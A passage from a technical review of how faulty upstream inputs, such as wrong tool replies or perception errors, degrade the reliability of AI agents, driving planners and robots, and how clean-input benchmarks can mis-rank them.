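|---|---|---|---|
| A, acts at once | 95.0 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| B, rechecks | 94.0 | 92.1 | 1.9 |

B overtakes A once misreads affect more than about 1.3% of invoices. In general, A stays ahead only if its lead on the clean test is larger than the difference between the two losses:

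V₀(A) − V₀(B) > loss(A) − loss(B)

The figures are invented, but it is plausible that rechecking does little harm when the inputs are correct. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), agents prompted to verify tool replies adopted fewer wrong ones and kept most of their accuracy when the replies were correct. The example also assumes that misreads are equally common on easy and hard invoices. If they occurred mostly on invoices that A would have mishandled anyway, they would hurt A's results less.

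The ranking reverses because the input loss depends on the agent, contrary to the premise that decision losses and input losses simply add up. But a ranking can stay the same even when the losses are unequal. If two agents never check and score 95% and 90% on clean text, the same misreads reduce their scores to 85.5% and 81%, which leaves their order unchanged.

### Errors that change a decision and errors that do not

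The size of an input error is a poor guide to its cost. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, measure errors in a self-driving car's perception by their effect on its planner, the software that chooses the car's path. The planner gives each action an expected utility (EU), a score for how good the outcome is likely to be. Let p be the true probabilities for the state of the road, q the probabilities that perception supplies, a* the best action given p, and a some alternative. The error changes the planner's preference for a* by

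Δξ = [EU(q, a*) − EU(q, a)] − [EU(p, a*) − EU(p, a)]

Li and Yang split every error into a planning-critical part, which changes the planner's preference for the right action over another action a, and a planning-invariant part, which does not. If the change, Δξ, is negative, the preference weakens, but the planner switches to a only if the drop is larger than the original preference.

In their example, a car 2 metres wide approaches a cone on a road 6 metres wide. The penalty is 10 for hitting the cone and 5 for a hard stop. The car hits the cone if it drives on and the cone is within 1 metre of the car's centre line. The table shows their two cases and, in the middle row, a variation in which perception puts the cone on the wrong side of the road.

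| True position of the cone | Perceived position | Preference for the right action, true → perceived | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 m to the left | 0–1 m to the left | 5 → −5 | A needless hard stop |
| 2–3 m to the left | 2–3 m to the right | 5 → 5 | No effect |
| Anywhere within 1.5 m of the centre | Within 0.5 m of the centre | 1.7 → 5 | The car rightly stops, with more confidence |

An error of 5 metres does no harm here, while an error of 2 metres forces a hard stop, so a tester who graded perception by average distance error would rank the two the wrong way round. Similarly, an agent can pay an invoice correctly even if text recognition garbles the supplier's entire postal address, but one wrong digit in the account number can misdirect the money.

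How much a perception error matters also depends on the planner. Li and Yang compare two cars travelling at 14 metres per second. The first brakes gently and needs about 30 metres to stop, while the second brakes harder and needs about 20. If perception misses a stationary obstacle 25 metres ahead, the error makes little difference to the first car, which would have hit the obstacle anyway, but the second could have stopped in time. So a company that changes its planner also changes which perception errors matter, even if the sensors stay the same.

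An error that is harmless for one decision can still matter later if the agent stores the false value and uses it again.

### When a clean test is enough

A clean test can replace an end-to-end test when the agent's real inputs are as good as the test's. This may be true of an agent that reads only from a well-maintained internal database, or one whose harness corrects faults before they reach the agent, such as by repeating a call that timed out.

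A clean test can also rank agents correctly when upstream errors are rare compared with the gaps between the agents' scores. If 1% of tasks contain an error, and an agent behaves as before on the rest, its score can fall by at most one point. So if errors never help an agent, one with a five-point lead stays ahead as long as fewer than 5% of tasks contain an error. This limit applies to the share of tasks, not of tool calls, because a task with many calls has many chances to contain an error.

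When errors are more frequent, the ranking still holds if the errors are planning-invariant or reduce each agent's performance by about the same amount. A tester can't assume the reductions are equal when some agents check their inputs and others don't. Running a sample of the tasks with real inputs would show whether they differ.

Even when none of these conditions holds, a clean test can show which scores are unachievable. The best possible score with partial information can't exceed the best possible with full information, since an agent with full information could always ignore the extra information. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes how designers of planning software use the best full-information score as a quick upper bound.

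A particular agent will probably do no better on flawed inputs than on clean ones. Exceptions are possible because the agent's mistakes can offset errors in the inputs. For example, a car that brakes too late may drive better with a sensor that makes obstacles seem closer than they are. Such luck is a poor basis for deployment, so a company that needs 98% of invoices to be right can reject an agent that gets 95% right on error-free text, without scanning any pages.

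## How one bad input affects the rest of a task

Suppose the invoice agent's first lookup returns the wrong supplier's record. The agent then files the bill under that supplier, checks the account number against that record, and emails the supplier a confirmation. The later tools all work properly and return accurate information, but about the wrong company. The damage from one bad input depends on how many later steps use it and whether the agent notices the error before then.

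### Multiplying the risk

Let e be the probability that a step introduces an error serious enough to spoil the task, and c the share of such errors that the agent catches before using them. Each step then adds an uncaught error with probability e(1 − c). If the steps are independent and a single uncaught error makes the task fail, the probability of success over n steps is

success = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

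The table applies this formula to an error rate of 2% per step.

| Share caught (c) | Uncaught errors per step | Success over 50 steps | Task length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 0.8 | 0.4% | 82% | 173 steps |
| 0.95 | 0.1% | 95% | 693 steps |

An agent that catches none of its errors fails almost two-thirds of 50-step tasks, even though 98% of its steps are free of errors. The last column comes from solving the formula for n. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same calculation for an agent that never corrects itself, and uses it to argue that small gains in accuracy per step make much longer tasks possible. Gains in catching errors have the same effect. An agent that catches 95% of errors instead of 80% misses a quarter as many, so it can handle tasks four times as long with the same chance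 of success.

All of this assumes that the steps are independent. At 2% per step, a 50-step task contains one error on average. But suppose one supplier's invoices, which make up 2% of tasks, come out of the scanner unreadable, so every step on them goes wrong. If the other 98% of tasks contain no errors, they succeed even with an agent that catches no errors. If instead every task contains exactly one error, the same agent completes none of them. So at an error rate of 2% per step, this agent's success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

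Real errors, especially systematic ones, often cluster in certain tasks. If half of the tasks contain no errors and steps in the other half go wrong 4% of the time, an agent that catches nothing succeeds on 56% of tasks, compared with 36% if the same errors were spread evenly. This is another reason to count the share of tasks that contain an error as well as the share of steps.

### Upstream errors and the agent's own mistakes

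The rate e combines upstream errors with the agent's own mistakes, such as adding two amounts wrongly. Suppose each kind affects 1% of steps, and the agent catches 90% of its own mistakes but only half of the upstream errors. It would complete 74% of 50-step tasks in real use and 95% in a clean test. If its developer removed all of the agent's own mistakes, the clean score would rise to 100%, but success in real use would rise only to 78%.

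It can be hard to tell the two kinds apart in the record of a failed task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) used a language model to trace 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the first fault that led to the failure. The fault began in the agents' own goals, plans and notes in 71 runs, and in the tool interface or the outside environment in only 12. An agent that mostly reads scanned paper might show a different balance. The paper also reports a text search of 58 failed runs of one system, which found that 26 had ended when a model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The original labellers had mostly blamed a different agent for these failures.

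### The quadratic bound for imitators

The classic result on compounding errors concerns learners that copy an expert, a method called behaviour cloning. Ross and Bagnell (2010) supposed that the learner chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. After one mistake, the learner may find itself in a situation the expert never met. It then has no example to copy and may go wrong at every remaining step. In a task of H steps, a mistake at step t can spoil H − t + 1 steps. Adding up ε(H − t + 1) over all the steps gives εH(H + 1)/2, which grows with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound on the expected loss, up to a constant factor, as

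min{H, εH²}

With one mistake per thousand steps, the sum comes to about 1.3 spoiled steps in a 50-step task and 125 in a 500-step task. A learner that got back on track after each mistake would spoil only 0.05 steps in the shorter task and 0.5 in the longer one.

This bound applies to the number of spoiled steps, while the formula (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ gives the share of tasks that succeed. If one uncaught error is enough to make a task fail, later errors can't lower the success rate further, but they can add to the harm. For example, an agent that has chosen the wrong supplier may go on to misfile ten bills.

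The bound describes the worst case. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that it cannot be improved for behaviour cloning in general, but that in Ross and Bagnell's own worst case, a learner could match the expert after watching a single demonstration. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) lists many experiments in which errors did compound, along with remedies such as adding noise while the expert demonstrates, so that the learner also sees how to recover.

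Recent robot experiments suggest that compounding errors are sometimes blamed for problems that have another cause. Many robots perform better if they carry out several planned actions before looking again. One possible reason is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to build up. If so, the usual remedies for compounding, more training data and corrections from an expert, should remove most of the advantage. In a simulated furniture-assembly task, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that these remedies only modestly changed the best number of actions to take between looks. Giving the robot a longer memory had a larger effect, and with enough memory it did best, or nearly so, when it looked after every action.

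Also unlike these learners, many current language-model agents learn partly from reward, which can teach them to correct their mistakes as well as to copy good examples. The quadratic bound therefore describes what can happen when an agent has never learned to recover, but it doesn't predict how agents in general will behave.

### Failure rates on longer tasks

Time horizons offer a way to study compounding without counting steps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a person needs for it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute of human time. If T is the 50% horizon, success on a task of length t is then

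S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, meaning it succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of less than a minute. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, reasonably close to the predicted 19. Across models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant risk would make them about three times shorter. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

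Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis that used a more flexible curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The risk per minute is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. The estimates of κ were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord also warned that a different curve fits the data about equally well but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so nobody can yet say how long a task an agent could do with 99% reliability.

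But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve drawn across many tasks can't show that the risk falls within any one of them. Suppose that, at every length, half of the tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per minute and the other half 1%. Average success falls by 5.5% between zero and one minute, but by only 1.5% between 30 and 31 minutes, because hardly any of the harder tasks succeed at that length. The curve flattens even though the risk within each task never changes. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

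Zhao gets around the problem by using repeated runs of the same task. If the risk per minute is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a similar task twice as long. If the risk falls as the task goes on, succeeding twice at the shorter task is harder, and if the risk rises, it is easier. In METR's published data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, including o3 and GPT-5, the evidence pointed to a rising risk. In the newer release, nine of the ten strongest models show a rising risk in the main analysis, but none does when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times.

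These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, such as the independence of repeated runs. A rising risk could mean either that mistakes build up during a task or that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to do it. METR's data also include failures of every kind, so the effect of a single bad input can't be isolated from them.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

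Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier mistakes make a model less accurate. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. To test whether this was due to the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it, the team rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly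 perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors.

Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Many current agents use reasoning models, so the effect is probably weaker in them than the original figures suggest.

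A follow-up with the same family of models, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), used an easier task in which the model added 1 to a counter and wrote out the result at each step. The counter stayed accurate, unlike the running total in the earlier test. Inserting extra blocks of text reduced accuracy far more on the counter, which the model had to carry from step to step, than on the current item.

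In their experiment, Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the model's own answers. A wrong reply from a tool is not the model's own mistake, so the experiment doesn't show that wrong tool replies make an agent more careless. Such replies can do harm more directly, when later steps use the wrong value.

### Planting an error and following it

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin et al., 2026) simulates a retail environment with 327 tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent has to search for tools and often uses the output of one call as the input for the next. In some runs, the environment replaces tools the agent needs with broken ones but always leaves at least one working route to the answer. Some broken tools return an explicit error, while others return a wrong value without warning, such as "tuna" as the status of a refund.

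Across four models, agents used the bad value as an input to a later call after 42.2% of silent failures. The figure was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. Agents never did this after an explicit error, which contains no value to pass on. But after these errors they sometimes searched for tools that needed the missing output instead of looking for another way to proceed.

The 42.2% figure measures only the first step in the chain, because PlanBench-XL rejects calls that use values from unreliable replies. A real service would often answer those calls and give the agent more misleading information. Wrong values in real use may also be harder to notice than "tuna".

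Longer detours also lower the success rate. GPT-5.4 solved 52% of tasks with no tools blocked, about 30% when one working route remained, and about 11% when the only working route was the longest one.

Another experiment corrupted the agent's request and left the tools intact. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) intercepted the first call in each run and changed one argument to a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. In that case, the agent received a correct report about the wrong city. Each corrupted run had a clean counterpart with the same task and model, so the effect of the change can be estimated.

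| Pairs of runs | Number of pairs | Wrong answers, clean | Wrong answers, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| Corrupted run made at least one call, and no call failed validation | 376 | 26.3% | 71.0% |

The effect across all pairs is smaller because many agents never made a valid call, so there was nothing to corrupt. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 corrupted runs, so its results hardly changed, but an agent that doesn't use its tools is of little use. The second row is closer to the effect of a false value that gets through, though it is not a strict causal estimate, since the selection depends on how the corrupted runs went.

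In that second group, agents answered 277 tasks correctly in the clean runs and still answered 91 of them, about a third, correctly after the corruption. Across all pairs, 286 answers changed from right to wrong. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, although it had almost always written the right one the first time.

The measured rise in wrong answers depends heavily on how the answers are graded. A panel of three language models graded the same pairs and found a rise of only 2.5 points. Their reference texts described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", but did not give the correct answer. In earlier versions of the study, Gurram relied on such grading and divided the spread of errors into stages. Gurram withdrew the stage figures in the revised version because the stage scores did not measure the spread of errors.

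Errors can do more damage when a system stores them. In *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) gave eight models office workflows in which several steps concern the same customer account, document or support ticket. Before the first step, they inserted a note identifying the wrong record into the history. They compared several ways of handling the record's identifier.

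| Method | Actions on the wrong record | Needless requests for clarification | Workflows completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Keep the first identifier throughout | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0% |
| A second model re-reads the original request | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |

A rule requiring agents to keep the first identifier tripled the number of wrong actions. For Claude Opus 4.5 the number rose from 52 to 442, so without the rule, the model had usually avoided acting on the planted record. Having agents re-read the request prevented most wrong actions, but they asked many more unnecessary questions and completed slightly fewer workflows. Those drawbacks may be acceptable for payments but not for meeting notes.

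In runs without planted errors, agents that started with the right record later acted on a wrong one in 18% of workflows. Keeping the identifier fixed eliminated this drift. But it also locks in a wrong identifier, so a designer who uses this rule also needs to check the identifier against the original request.

A wrong identifier can also make later lookups return the wrong information. If an agent has the wrong account and looks up the account's owner, even a correct database will return the wrong person. Checking the owner against the account won't reveal the error, because the two match.

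### A scoring rule that hides recovery

Some benchmarks compare each call an agent makes with a fixed list of correct calls. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, found that this scoring can make recovery impossible to observe. They tested five open-weight models on chains of up to eight calls. Each tool turned one number into another by a hidden formula, and the agent had to choose the next tool based on whether the latest number was odd or even.

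Suppose an agent should have received 412 but chose the wrong tool and received 957. If it then follows the rule perfectly, it will call the right tool for 957, but the fixed list still has 412 as the input. The agent can't work out that number because the formulas are hidden, so every later call counts as wrong, however well the agent reasons. The team observed no return to the listed path after 580 wrong steps, and they would have expected only 0.006 returns by chance. The scores would have been the same whether an agent corrected a fifth of its mistakes or none.

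Standard statistical checks did not reveal the problem. The scoring rule set the severity of an error at 1, meaning that no later step could be correct, but the team's fitted model of how errors spread estimated it at 0.92 for one agent and 0.73 for another.

The remedy is to score each call by whether it follows correctly from the value the agent actually has. By this measure, an earlier error reduced the accuracy of later calls by 15% for one small model and 32% for another. Most of the apparent damage had come from the scoring. Both estimates have wide uncertainty ranges, and to get an argument right in this test, the agent only had to copy a number from the previous turn.

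The alternative measure is also limited, because an agent that continues perfectly from a wrong number still gives a wrong final answer. Noorain and colleagues therefore report both measures. With the fixed list, Llama-3.1-8B was correct on 57% of steps in six-call chains when the experimenters supplied a correct history, but on only 18% when it had to continue from its own earlier calls. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the larger models, made no mistakes in 298 steps, so the test could not show how it would handle one.

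A benchmark for invoice agents could have the same problem. Suppose an agent pays 7,480 on a bill of 1,480, notices the mistake and asks for 6,000 back. A fixed list of correct calls would not include a refund request, so the repair would count as another error.

### How often agents repair errors

Agents do repair many errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of agents working on websites and in desktop applications. The agents resolved 725 of these errors (52%) without outside help, often within a few steps. They resolved 55% in the desktop set and 33% in the web set, where missing screenshots may have made some repairs hard to confirm. In 172 cases, the agent resolved the error without any visible sign that it had recognised one.

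Other results look much worse. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), computer-use agents took over from points in their own failed runs, with no warning that anything was wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered completely in at most 7.7% of cases. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of tasks when given a clean start and three attempts, but recognised at most 18.5% of the errors it inherited. Wang, Wen and colleagues found evidence against the original error in 72% of their 95 failed runs, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it.

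These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies cover different errors. Duan and colleagues include successful runs, in which agents had often repaired their errors. Studies that start from failed runs leave out those repairs and concentrate on the errors agents handle worst. The kind of error also helps explain the high repair rate. An agent that types a city into the wrong box will often see the problem in the next screenshot, but a misread amount on an invoice may look normal at every later step.

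In the simulated survival world of *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they struggled when no error message prompted them to act. Some recoveries were very slow. One agent had 468 building sites rejected before it placed seven successfully.

An agent can fix an error and still fail the task. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) examined financial modeling tasks in which agents ran into at least one error. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed an error in 50% of these tasks and produced a fully correct result in 45%. MiniMax M2.5 fixed an error almost as often, in 47%, but produced a fully correct result in only 9%.

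Multiplying step errors as if agents never repaired any therefore underestimates their success rate. With the same 2% error rate and 50 steps, repairing a third of errors, as in Gurram's second group, would raise success from 36% to 51%. Repairing 52%, as in Duan and colleagues' records, would raise it to 62%. It isn't safe to assume either share for another system. A tester should estimate c separately for explicit and silent errors, since an agent may catch nearly all explicit errors but few silent ones.

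Timing also limits what a repair can achieve. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Actions outside the agent are even harder to reverse. An invoice agent that discovers a misread account number before it pays can correct the number and continue. After paying, it can still correct its records, but whether the company gets its money back depends on the bank and the recipient.

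## Driving systems, robots and aircraft with faulty sensing

In much self-driving software, a perception system turns camera images and laser measurements into a list of surrounding objects, each with a position, size, direction and speed. A planner then uses the list to choose a path. The list usually contains some errors. The perception system may miss a pedestrian, place a van a metre too far away or report a car that isn't there.

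In a simulator, the tester knows where every object really is and can therefore measure the oracle gap directly.

### Three ways to test a planner

The test that takes the least computing gives the planner the true positions from the simulator. A more realistic test generates the data that the car's sensors would record and runs the real detector on them, which takes a lot of computing. A perception error model is a compromise between the two, a small program that learns from examples what errors a particular detector makes. Given the true positions, it returns a list that the detector might have produced, without using sensor data.

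*A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) compared all three in the driving simulator CARLA. The planner followed a fixed route and braked for obstacles. The real detector located vehicles and pedestrians from lidar (laser scanner) data.

| Planner's input | Collisions with vehicles | Median time between collisions | Average share of route completed |
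|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 23 | 471 seconds | 91% |
| Error model | 63 | 63 seconds | 94% |
| Real detector | 60 | 41 seconds | 82% |

The car had 23 collisions even with perfect information, so perception was not its only problem. But a test using only true positions would have shown fewer than half as many collisions as occurred with the real detector. The error model came close to the real detector's collision count. It was less accurate on route completion because it could miss or misplace real objects but could not add false ones, while the real detector sometimes mistook street furniture for an obstacle and disrupted the planner.

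A simpler approach is to add random noise to the true positions, but this can leave out the errors that matter most. In another of the team's tests, the car followed a vehicle that suddenly changed lanes and revealed a parked car. The car's path differed from its path with the real detector by 4.9 metres on average, whether it was given noisy positions or true ones. The noise moved objects slightly but never removed any, so it didn't reproduce the missed objects that delayed the braking. The learned error model, which included missed objects, reduced the difference to 0.4 metres and cut the computing time about twentyfold compared with the real detector.

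### EMPERROR: fitting a model to a detector's mistakes

The 2021 model treated each object separately, but a detector's errors often depend on the whole scene. A camera-based detector may report one car twice, at two distances along the same line of sight, or misjudge the direction of a whole row of parked cars. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) presents an error model that can reproduce such patterns.

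They used nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded drives with labels for the true objects. They trained a detector on one part of the training recordings and ran it on another part. This gave them pairs of lists, one with the true objects and one with what the detector reported. If S is the true scene, M the map and B̂ the detector's list, the error model learns

P(B̂ | S, M) = ∫ P(B̂ | S, M, Z) P(Z | S, M) dZ

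Z is a set of hidden numbers that describe a pattern of errors. During training, one network takes both lists and infers a Z that could explain the differences between them. A second network learns to predict the likely range of Z from the true scene alone. A third turns the scene and a value of Z into a list of reported objects. After training, a tester needs only the second and third networks, and can draw different values of Z to get different plausible mistakes for the same scene. The model also has 128 spare slots for objects that don't exist, so it can produce false detections.

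Hanselmann and colleagues fitted the model to three camera-based detectors and used it to test a planner that had learned from human driving. They first ran the planner with the most likely errors, then searched for harmful ones by adjusting Z step by step to bring the planned path closer to another object. To keep the errors plausible, they limited each number in Z to within κ standard deviations of its average. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the planned path hit something.

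| Detector | Real detector | Most likely errors | Harmful errors, κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40 | 3.56 | 4.27 | 5.09 | 5.88 |
| BEVFormer | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 | 5.27 | 6.20 |
| StreamPETR | 3.40 | 3.58 | 4.77 | 5.35 | 6.28 |

With the most likely errors, the collision rate was within 0.2 points of the real detector's, which suggests that the model is a fair substitute. The largest increase under the search was from 3.36% to 6.20% of scenes. The search picks the worst errors it can find, so these rates are not forecasts for ordinary driving. But the harmful errors were not unusually large. For DETR3D, they were about the same size as the detector's real errors on the same recordings, or smaller. Some made the planner brake or accelerate suddenly.

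The collisions in this test are also hypothetical. The planner proposed a path for the next three seconds, and the team checked whether that path crossed the recorded position of another object. A real car would update its sensor readings a moment later and might correct its course. The team did not run the planner on true positions, so the 85% is not an oracle gap.

### Accurate perception that still causes a crash

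Engineers often grade a detector separately, with a score that combines missed objects and errors in position, direction and speed. This score gives no extra weight to errors that can change the planner's decision. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for errors that would lower the score as little as possible and still make a car crash.

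They tested two planners in five CARLA scenarios, including overtaking and turning across traffic. Before the search, they adjusted the system until it had no collisions in 100 random draws from an error model in each scenario. They then hid one vehicle at a time from the planner to see which omissions caused a crash, and found the shortest time a vehicle had to be hidden to cause one. Starting from these shortest omissions, the program made small random changes, such as restoring some missed detections and shifting others slightly. It kept a change only if the perception score rose and the car still crashed.

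In the left-turn scenario, the final sequence contained 389 correct detections and one miss, with an average position error of 6 centimetres. It scored 0.98 on the nuScenes detection score, where 1 is perfect, yet the car crashed. Most of the harmful sequences scored above the 99th percentile of a leading detector's results on real recordings. Following another car in the same lane was harder to disrupt. The best-scoring crash in that scenario needed 148 missed detections out of 475 and scored 0.81.

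A high perception score therefore doesn't guarantee safe driving, but the experiment doesn't show how often such crashes would happen. When the team added small random changes to the harmful sequences, many of the crashes disappeared. So each sequence is a rare combination of errors, and many similar combinations are harmless. The team could not calculate the total probability of all the harmful combinations, so they warn against assuming it is negligible. Random testing gives limited reassurance, because if 3% of a detector's error patterns caused a crash, 100 random draws would still miss all of them about 5% of the time.

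### Planners that cannot see

Some driving tests give good scores to planners that have no perception. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes a small network that received the car's recent path and speed but no camera images or lidar data. It predicted the human driver's path with about 20% less error than planners that used perception, although those planners had fewer collisions.

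This was an open-loop test, in which the planner proposes a path but never drives it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, attribute such results to the simple driving in nuScenes. On a straight road at steady speed, a planner can predict the next few seconds well by continuing the car's current motion. Even planners that received camera images relied mainly on the car's own speed and similar data. Faulty cameras would hardly affect their scores, but only because the test requires so little visual information.

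An August 2026 audit of the driving benchmark NAVSIM showed that a blind planner can also win because of a fault in the scoring software. NAVSIM simulates the car following a planner's proposed path in a recorded scene and checks whether it collides, leaves the road, keeps its lane and makes progress. It scores the human driver's recorded path the same way. If the human's path fails a check, the planner automatically passes that check. The rule is meant to avoid penalising a planner for something the human driver also did.

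*When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested two planners that received no information about other road users. One drove straight ahead and the other followed the route. The table gives their scores out of 100, first using the official software as installed and then using a more stable calculation of the car's motion.

| Driver | Official software as installed | Stable calculation |
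|---|---|---|
| Blind, drives straight | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| Blind, follows the route | 79.2 | 45.1 |
| Replay of the human driver | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| DiffusionDrive, a learned planner | 73.7 | 85.3 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 67.1 | 86.2 |

With certain versions of the numerical libraries, the software miscalculated the simulated car's speed and sent it far off the road. The straight-driving planner ended up a median of 68 kilometres off its path, and the human replay 7 kilometres. Because the human replay failed the road and lane position checks in almost every scene, the forgiveness rule let every planner pass them. The collision checks still counted, but a car that far away was unlikely to hit anyone. When the team switched off the forgiveness rule and left the miscalculation in place, the human replay and the straight-driving planner both scored zero. When they corrected the calculation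 and kept the rule, the straight-driving planner came last again.

These results apply only to the configuration that Wei and colleagues audited. The researchers could not tell how many published scores the fault had affected, because papers rarely list the versions of their numerical libraries. The check is useful for any benchmark, because if removing an input barely lowers the score, the benchmark can't show how well a system handles errors in that input. A tester could check an invoice benchmark by giving the agent blank pages.

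### Robots with true and estimated perception

Several robot experiments measure the oracle gap on the same tasks. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) tested a simulated robot that does household tasks, such as clearing the dishes from a living room, with a simulated human partner. The language model Llama 3.1 70B controlled both, using a text description of the rooms, the furniture and the objects found so far. In one condition the simulator supplied a correct description, and in the other, vision software built it from the robot's camera and depth data.

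The pair completed 57% of tasks with correct descriptions and 30% with the vision software, a drop of 27 points. The average number of simulation steps almost doubled. The vision software made mistakes such as labelling a shelf as a table, and the model had trouble correcting them. Replacing perfect movement skills with learned ones had caused a smaller drop of 16 points, from 73% to 57%.

In *HomeRobot*, Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues (2023) had a simulated robot find an object in an unfamiliar home, pick it up and put it on a named piece of furniture. The robot received either the true label for every part of the image or labels from DETIC, an object detector. The table compares two versions of the robot.

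| Robot | Found the object: true labels → DETIC | Completed the task: true labels → DETIC |
|---|---|---|
| All skills learned | 66.6% → 21.7% | 14.8% → 0.4% |
| Rule-based navigation, other skills learned | 56.5% → 29.4% | 13.2% → 0.5% |

The robot with learned navigation was ten points better at finding the object than the one with rule-based navigation when both were given true labels, but almost eight points worse when they used the real detector. The learned skills had been trained on true labels. The rule-based navigator built a map as it moved, which helped it cope with inconsistent labels.

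The HomeRobot results also show that a gap in percentage points can make a large effect look small. A robot that completes only 14.8% of tasks with perfect labels can't lose more than 14.8 points, yet this one lost nearly all of its successes without them. *HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report* (Kuzma, Humennyy and Partsey, 2024) describes an entry with better image labelling and other changes that raised the challenge's baseline success rate sevenfold, a gain of only 2.4 points.

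A robot trained on clean inputs can still work with imperfect perception. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, tested 12 language models that control robots by writing programs. Average success was highest when the programs received the true positions of objects. The team then trained one small model using only true positions, because a perception error can make a correct program fail and teach the model the wrong lesson. When they tested the model with real perception software, training had raised its success at stacking cubes from 4% to 44% in simulation and from 12% to 76% on a real robot arm. However, the model learned to write programs that call vision tools, so it never had to interpret the images itself, and the tasks were simpler than searching a house.

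When these models could see the results of their first program and try again, the program's text output usually helped them succeed more often. Adding raw camera images made them succeed less often than with text output alone. They did best when a second model described the images in words.

More recent comparisons come from object-goal navigation, in which a robot has to find a type of object in an unfamiliar building. In *Stairway to Success*, a system from May 2025, a newer detector raised the success rate by 4.5 points over an older one, and perfect detection added another 4.9, so the newer detector closed about half of the gap. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) reports a gain of 6.8 points from fine-tuning an existing detector for the setting.

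But a large gap remains in some newer systems. In *StopWatch* (2026), true information about the goal raised success from about 70% to about 92%. Correcting only the estimated distance to the goal accounted for nine of those 22 points, and most of the rest came from recognising the goal. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a robot's planning improved during training, but visual recognition failures continued to limit its success.

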